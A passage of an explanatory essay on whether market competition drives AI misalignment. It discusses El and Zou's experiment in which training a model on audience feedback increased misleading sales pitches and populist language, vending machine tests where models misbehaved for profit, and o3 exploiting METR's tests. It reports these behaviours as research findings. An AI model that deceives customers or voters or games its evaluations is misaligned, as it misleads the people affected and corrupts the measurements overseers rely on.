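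The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches rose by 18 per cent on average and populist language by 19 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

To see whether the gains would carry over to real customers, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, but they only read the descriptions. Somebody who bought the watch case would find out what it was made of, and could return it or leave a bad review. Voters get fewer chances to punish an invented claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish such claims in ways their simulation doesn't capture.

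Even with these limits, the experiment adds to the vending machine tests, in which models misbehaved after somebody told them to do whatever it took to make money. In this experiment, competition changed the models themselves through an ordinary commercial choice about how to train them. Developers can refuse to make that choice. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

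### Whether fixing the market would fix the machine

Christiano said in an interview that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He was talking about oversight. If an AI system recommends a decision that its owner can't understand, an owner with no rivals can refuse and miss some opportunities, but an owner with rivals may have to accept or fall behind. If he is right, ending the competition would solve most of the problem.

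Ending the race would give developers more time, but they would still have to find out how to build a safe machine. OpenAI's o3 exploited METR's tests, probably because its training had rewarded high scores, and a public laboratory that trained its models the same way could get the same result. Two of El and Zou's three tasks didn't involve selling anything. A ministry has no shareholders, but if it trained a model to raise the ministry's approval ratings, the model could still learn to mislead the public.

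The opposite hope is that safe AI would fix the market. According to one reply to Critch's story about the production web, a company whose AI is truly aligned with its owners would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, but it would seem to have no reason to use its resources against their interests. If every company had such an AI, it is hard to see who would use up the drinking water.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, each with one owner, and each can earn its owner 1 point by polluting a river. Each company's pollution takes 0.002 points from every owner. A perfectly loyal AI advises its owner to pollute, because he gains 1 point and loses only 0.002. If all 1,000 owners follow this advice, each gains 1 point but loses 2, so all of them end up worse off even though every AI did what its owner wanted. A loyal and clever AI might also advise its owner to support a law against polluting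 the river, so alignment would help if people could still pass one.

The critics' own programme also contains a conflict. Chiang complained that antitrust law was too weak. The usual remedy for a monopoly is more competition, but breaking up an AI company creates more companies that can race each other. A single public laboratory would have no one to race, but it would hold more power than any company Chiang has criticized, and it would have to get the machine's goal right without a competitor to expose its mistakes.
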